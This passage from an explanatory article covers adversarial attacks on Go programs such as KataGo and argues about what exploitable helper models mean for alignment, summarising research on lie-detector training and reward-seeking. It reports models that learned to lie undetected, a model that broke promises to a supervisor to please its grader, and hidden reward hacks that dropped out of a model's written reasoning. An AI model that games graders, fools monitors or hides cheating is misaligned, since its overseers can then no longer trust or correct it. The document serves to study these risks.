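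Other programs share the weakness. With no further training, and still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that beat top professionals. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never win such games. In concurrent work, *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Finbarr Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar method to attack a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. They won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that the replica's strength was somewhere between that of a top-300 player and slightly above the best human, so the result is weaker evidence about superhuman play.

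People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. The attacker itself is a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games KGS ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

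### Attempts at a defence

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions he had picked by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won 5.9% of games against the new network without search and almost none when the network used search. The team then trained the attacker for about 50% longer, and it won 47% of games against the network searching with 4,096 visits.

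*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) examined this defence further and tested two more, using the same attack method throughout. The last column of the table compares the attacker's total training, including that of the networks it started from, with the training of the program it attacks.

| Defence | Attacker | Wins, by KataGo's visits | Attacker's compute |
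|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round cyclic | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | New "atari" cyclic | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
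| Nine rounds of training | New "stall" cyclic | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 2.5% at 512 | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a loop, the attacker leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The rules then forbid the capture KataGo needs to recover, because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. Early in 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the retrained cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues retrained a 2023 attacker for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the new network, and got the 75% and 56%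 win rates in the table.

For the second defence, the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the attackers it had trained against. It also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games at 4,096 visits to the undefended network it had started from.

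Over the nine rounds, the defender used 282 GPU-days of compute and the attackers used 5,114, so defending against a known attack takes far less compute than finding new attacks to train on. The defence was also stronger than the low-visit results suggest, because the two attackers that had never played its earlier versions hardly ever won at 4,096 visits. Those attackers might have done better with more training. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat deep search, so a plateau in an attacker's progress is weak evidence that a program is safe.

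Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play to test a suggestion by Wu. KataGo and its rivals used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might learn a local test of a group's safety that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. By the team's estimate, theirs plays like a top human at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker still won a few games against it, and a retrained attacker won most. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it trained and grew stronger. The team concludes that convolution isn't the cause and suspects self-play, where a program only meets opponents that evaluate positions as it does, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might cope. The attack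 took a lot of compute in this case, as retraining the attacker alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

The team's interpretation of these results changed. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's earlier summary of the study, stressed "several qualitatively new adversarial strategies" that overcame the defences. The final paper says that most of the reliable attacks are versions of the cyclic attack, as the table shows. The gift attack is the one exception, and it works less well as KataGo searches more. The later interpretation makes the defences look worse, because they couldn't fix even one known weakness. A person who learns to defend against one version can defend against them all, usually by capturing the small group inside the loop in time, but the networks had to learn each variant almost separately. But the results are now weaker evidence that a strong program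 has endless unrelated flaws.

### The networks of 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since May 2024, the date of the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. According to the project's log on KataGo's training site, a much larger network joined the self-play run in April 2026. Version 1.17.0 added official support for transformers in July, the first ones entered the training run in August, and the highest-rated network is now a transformer. The log records gains in strength and speed but doesn't mention cyclic groups, so it is unknown whether these networks still lose to a retrained attacker. The 2024 experiment and concurrent work by T.-L. Wu and colleagues both give little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone fixed the problem. In Wu's work, a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional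 network of similar size but still got some wrong.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

Once people could beat KataGo almost at will, some objected to calling it superhuman. A 2023 LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, argued that even the strongest programs probably didn't qualify, because strong human players could beat them.

KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary play. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best professionals, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, apparently without using anything like the cyclic attack. Pelrine, who is not a professional, had used that attack to beat a KataGo program while giving it a nine-stone head start. No single rating can describe a player with both results. Wang and colleagues note that their own estimates of KataGo's strength assume transitivity, which their attack violates.

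Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over for a few moves, without hindsight, and reliably get a much better result. None of the programs they tested meets it, because an amateur could stop the attacks nearly every time.

Programmers already knew that Go programs misjudged loops, but not that an opponent could reliably create them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before their attacker did. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who simply try to play good Go, but those who know how to exploit the flaw can beat it. That weakness matters more than KataGo's usual strength to anyone who plans to train one AI against the judgement of another.

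## What exploitable AI would mean for alignment

In March 2023, four months after the first version of the Go paper, Gleave and Euan McLean argued that weaknesses like KataGo's would cause many plans for alignment to fail. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Their argument, in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, has three premises:

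1. Most alignment methods use one AI to train or check another. The main system is the AI that will act in the world, and helpers are the AIs that score or inspect it. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model.
2. Helpers are exploitable, like every other machine-learning system that does anything complicated.
3. Training the main system to score well with a helper rewards it for exploiting that helper.

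The main system can therefore end up misaligned even if the people who trained the helper made no mistakes. Gleave and McLean worry about the capable system that learned to fool another AI. They don't expect the fooled AI to cause a catastrophe through its own confusion.

### The evidence for the premises

Gleave and McLean knew of no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. Outside Go, their main evidence came from image classifiers, which researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend. DensePure, one of the best defences, could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of a standard set of photographs if an attacker's changes were very faint. With changes three times as large, which people still can't see, the figure fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that a network called AlexNet had achieved on unaltered photographs in 2012. Defended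 classifiers were also less accurate on ordinary images, a loss that Gleave and McLean call the "robustness tax".

Gleave and McLean used KataGo to answer the hope that such mistakes would disappear once AI was as good as people.

The third premise doesn't require the main system to be clever or hostile. Training pushes it towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because of the helper's errors. The Go attacker began with random weights and was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% when KataGo had the no-passing rule.

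Gleave and McLean used their own judgement to rate five kinds of method by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward (RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning) | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
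| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they can't judge alone, for instance by having two AIs debate in front of a human. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a model that imitates a person, lets it consult copies of itself on parts of a hard question, and trains a new model to imitate the result. The model has no incentive to give its copies questions that would make them fail, but one bad answer could affect every answer that depends on it.

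Auditing tools inspect a model after training, so the model gets no training signal for fooling them. But few companies would discard an expensive model because it failed one check. They would probably change the training and try again, and each attempt is another chance of ending up with a model that passes without being any safer.

The top row is reward learning, the field Gleave started in. An agent that optimises a learned reward can do better than its demonstrator, but it also gains by exploiting the reward's mistakes. Imitation learning mostly avoids this problem because copying someone leaves little to exploit, but it stops at roughly human performance. Better ways of measuring rewards would remove the problem only if they could find rare errors before the optimiser did, which EPIC failed to do with the "Mirage" reward under random coverage.

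### Will robustness arrive in time?

Gleave and McLean count robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems "to cause catastrophic outcomes". They meant this as a low bar. AI systems would still meet it if attackers could always trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade, or could divert most of its resources for a while without lasting damage.

They gave a 20% chance that researchers would meet this standard before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They gave a 45% chance that researchers would meet it only afterward, and a 35% chance that they never would. By these estimates, helpers have an 80% chance of still being exploitable when developers train the first transformative systems.

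The case for a late solution is that much more money will depend on AI by then, and AI will be doing some of the research. Cryptography is a precedent. Codebreakers and codemakers were evenly matched for decades, but the AES cipher, adopted in 2001, has held up so far. The case that the problem will never be solved is that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders, and that intelligence does not prevent exploitation, since intelligent people still join cults that take their possessions or their lives.

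One reader pointed out that, by this definition, robustness would count as solved if an exploitable AI took over the world, because nobody would be left to exploit it. The odds of solving robustness in time also depend on when transformative AI arrives. Gleave and McLean accepted that adversarial examples often look like incompetence, which is a reason to think that transformative AI is further away. If it arrived within a decade, they thought a solution in time was unlikely.

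### Fault-tolerant alignment

If AI helpers will probably stay exploitable, researchers could try to make them robust. Gleave and McLean thought robustness research was already crowded and had made only modest progress. They preferred fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that work even when some helpers fail. They compared this to computer security, where engineers fix bugs but also limit what a compromised program can do.

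One of their proposals is that developers could return the main system to an earlier checkpoint from time to time and train it again with the updated helper. Normally the helper scores the main system as it learns, so the helper has to resist each new exploit the first time it appears. With retraining, it only has to resist an exploit the second time. If the retrained system behaves very differently from the old one, this suggests that the old one had found an exploit.

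They also suggested using several helpers that work in different ways, such as one that looks for inputs that make the system misbehave and one that examines its internals. A system that fools one may not fool the others, but an attack on one model often works on another, and a capable system might combine attacks on several.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued in exchanges with Gleave during 2023 that fragile helpers are much less of a problem than this. Developers who use RLHF can keep collecting human ratings during training. If the main system learns to produce some kind of nonsense that gets a high score, the nonsense will appear among the outputs that people rate. They will rate it badly, and developers will update the reward model. The reward model may have other flaws, but it only has to be roughly right about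 what the main system is producing now, until the next batch of ratings arrives.

On this view, a fragile reward model just means developers need more human ratings, a problem known as poor sample efficiency. Greenblatt expected sample efficiency to improve as models grew and companies worked on it. He asked Gleave to complete the sentence "This lack of sample efficiency will be a serious problem because...".

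He also thought that hacking a reward model was harmless in itself. A model that has learned to produce high-scoring nonsense is a bad product, but it isn't scheming. Since even weak models can do this, developers would run into the problem early and have a commercial reason to fix it. He thought the same reasoning applied to debate and other kinds of scalable oversight. He accepted that the people giving feedback must not be fooled, and he assumed low stakes, where no single bad output does irreversible damage.

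Gleave replied that the number of ratings needed might grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits one at a time, but only linearly if the reward model generalized correctly from each fix. In the exponential case, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score everything. Researchers had already tried training models directly on adversarial examples, and the models were still vulnerable, so he saw no reason why RLHF would do better by accident.

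He also thought RLHF might have worked so far because the tasks were easy. It mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has from imitating text. Teaching a model to do something no human can do would take far more training, with more optimisation between rounds of human ratings.

Gleave's best reply is that people can't correct work they can't judge. If a task is so complex that developers need scalable oversight, the human may not notice that the main system has fooled the AI helper. As a possible solution, Gleave suggested that a helper could learn to answer "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious. He thought this was hard, but probably easier than full robustness.

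By July 2023 he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about ordinary RLHF. If the reward model keeps getting corrections, he wrote, then at worst the main system moves from one exploit to the next and ends up "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He expected this approach to work in practice with enough data and some tuning. He had already called himself a relative optimist who thought an improved version of RLHF might well be enough. This concession greatly weakens the concern in the table's top row, at least where people can tell good outputs from bad ones. The concern still applies to scalable oversight, which is meant for cases where they can't.

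The low-stakes assumption matters too. A researcher who had worked on Redwood's own robustness project agreed with Greenblatt about training but thought robustness was important for monitoring. If a company has a weaker, trusted model review a stronger model's actions, the stronger model may need to fool the reviewer only once to do something catastrophic. But it may not get many attempts, since a company that noticed one could shut it down.

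### Are larger language models harder to exploit?

Greenblatt's case relied on larger models learning more from each correction. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), part of Gleave's team, tested something close to this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. They took models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned most of them as classifiers for up to six tasks, such as detecting spam or picking the more helpful of two answers. An attack added a short string to an example the model had got right, and succeeded if the model then got it wrong.

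Size alone didn't reliably protect models from the attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

The team then trained the classifiers on attacked examples, adding 200 new ones in each round. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to become equally robust, which supports Greenblatt's view. They were also more robust when the attack string appeared at a new place near the end of the text. But no model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning, so the training generalized only partly.

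Attackers still had the advantage at every size. On the spam task, when the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker could keep the same 2% success rate by less than doubling its own compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually win if the trend continues, but they are extrapolating from models much smaller than today's best. Also, no one was correcting these classifiers while another AI learned to exploit them, so the study doesn't settle the argument about RLHF.

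### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the third premise much more directly by putting an imperfect helper, a lie detector, into training. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. They simulated cheap human labellers, who prefer a lie they haven't noticed, and expensive ones, who prefer the truth. The detector was a simple classifier that used a language model's internal activations to flag likely lies for the expensive labellers. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so the highest-scoring strategy was to lie without being detected.

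The results depended on the detector and on the training method:

- With reinforcement learning, where the model tries out its own answers, a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies led to a model that lied in over 85% of its answers. In one run with a detector that caught 57%, the figure was 93%.
- With a detector that caught 95%, the model lied in 8% of answers.
- A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model also kept the model honest, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies.
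- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of answers without a separate reward model, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

Training did teach models to exploit a weak helper, as Gleave and McLean had predicted, but developers could prevent most of it by limiting how hard they optimised. DPO greatly reduced the exploitation in this experiment. That supports Greenblatt's 2023 suggestion that DPO would avoid the problem, rather than Gleave's hunch that it would only hide it.

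*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with models of up to 405 billion parameters, was more encouraging. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Larger reward models' better sample efficiency also had a drawback, because with weaker detectors it helped them learn the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies. The final models still became more honest with size, partly because the larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began.

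The detector worked much worse on unfamiliar material. When the team trained it on answers written by other models and applied it to a model's own answers, it could flag more than half of the truthful ones. Both studies also used simulated labellers with fixed preferences, and every comparison was between a truth and a lie, which makes the task simpler than real feedback.

### Does exploiting a helper stay harmless?

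Greenblatt thought that occasionally rewarding a model for fooling its helper would have little effect on its behavior elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI have since produced evidence against this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one copy on invented documents describing what the grader rewards, and the other on documents saying the opposite. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

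A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded, even when that went against its developers' wishes. The trend was weaker on some of the other tests. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on tests was also far more sensitive to the grader. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

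Google accidentally ran into a related problem in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, that share stayed about the same. The run was small and not part of any released model, but the result is awkward for an argument that relies on people noticing and correcting exploits.

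Human feedback is also a smaller part of training than it was in 2023. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers now rely more on rewards that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests. Even if Greenblatt's defence of RLHF is right, it may not cover this kind of training, where nobody rates most of the outputs.

### Defences that held, and FAR.AI's present work

Some deployed defences have done better than Gleave and McLean's 2023 account would suggest. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to its *News* page, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, while breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. This shows that attacks aren't always cheap, though a better-funded attacker might still have succeeded. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences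 that some developers already use, which suggests that the gap is partly due to companies not adopting known methods. In other tests in 2025 and 2026, FAR.AI got past several models' safeguards, and also past layered filters.

Gleave's recent papers still favour several imperfect protections over one that has to be perfect. Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with a lie detector to use one that catches more than 90% of lies, keep the model close to an honest starting point, prefer methods that explore less, and reserve a separate monitor that isn't used in training. The separate monitor is similar to the 2023 proposal for independent helpers.

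FAR.AI now does much more than attack game-playing agents. It tests companies' models, advises the European Commission's AI Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and runs workshops for researchers and policymakers. In 2025 it secured over $30 million in funding commitments. Deception has become one of its main research topics. In a March 2026 post on its *News* page, FAR.AI described deception as a basic obstacle to confidence that a system is aligned, and hoped that tools for detecting it could also help to produce aligned systems. The lie-detector experiments are an early attempt at this. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the main bottleneck is collecting training examples that resemble the material the detector will judge.
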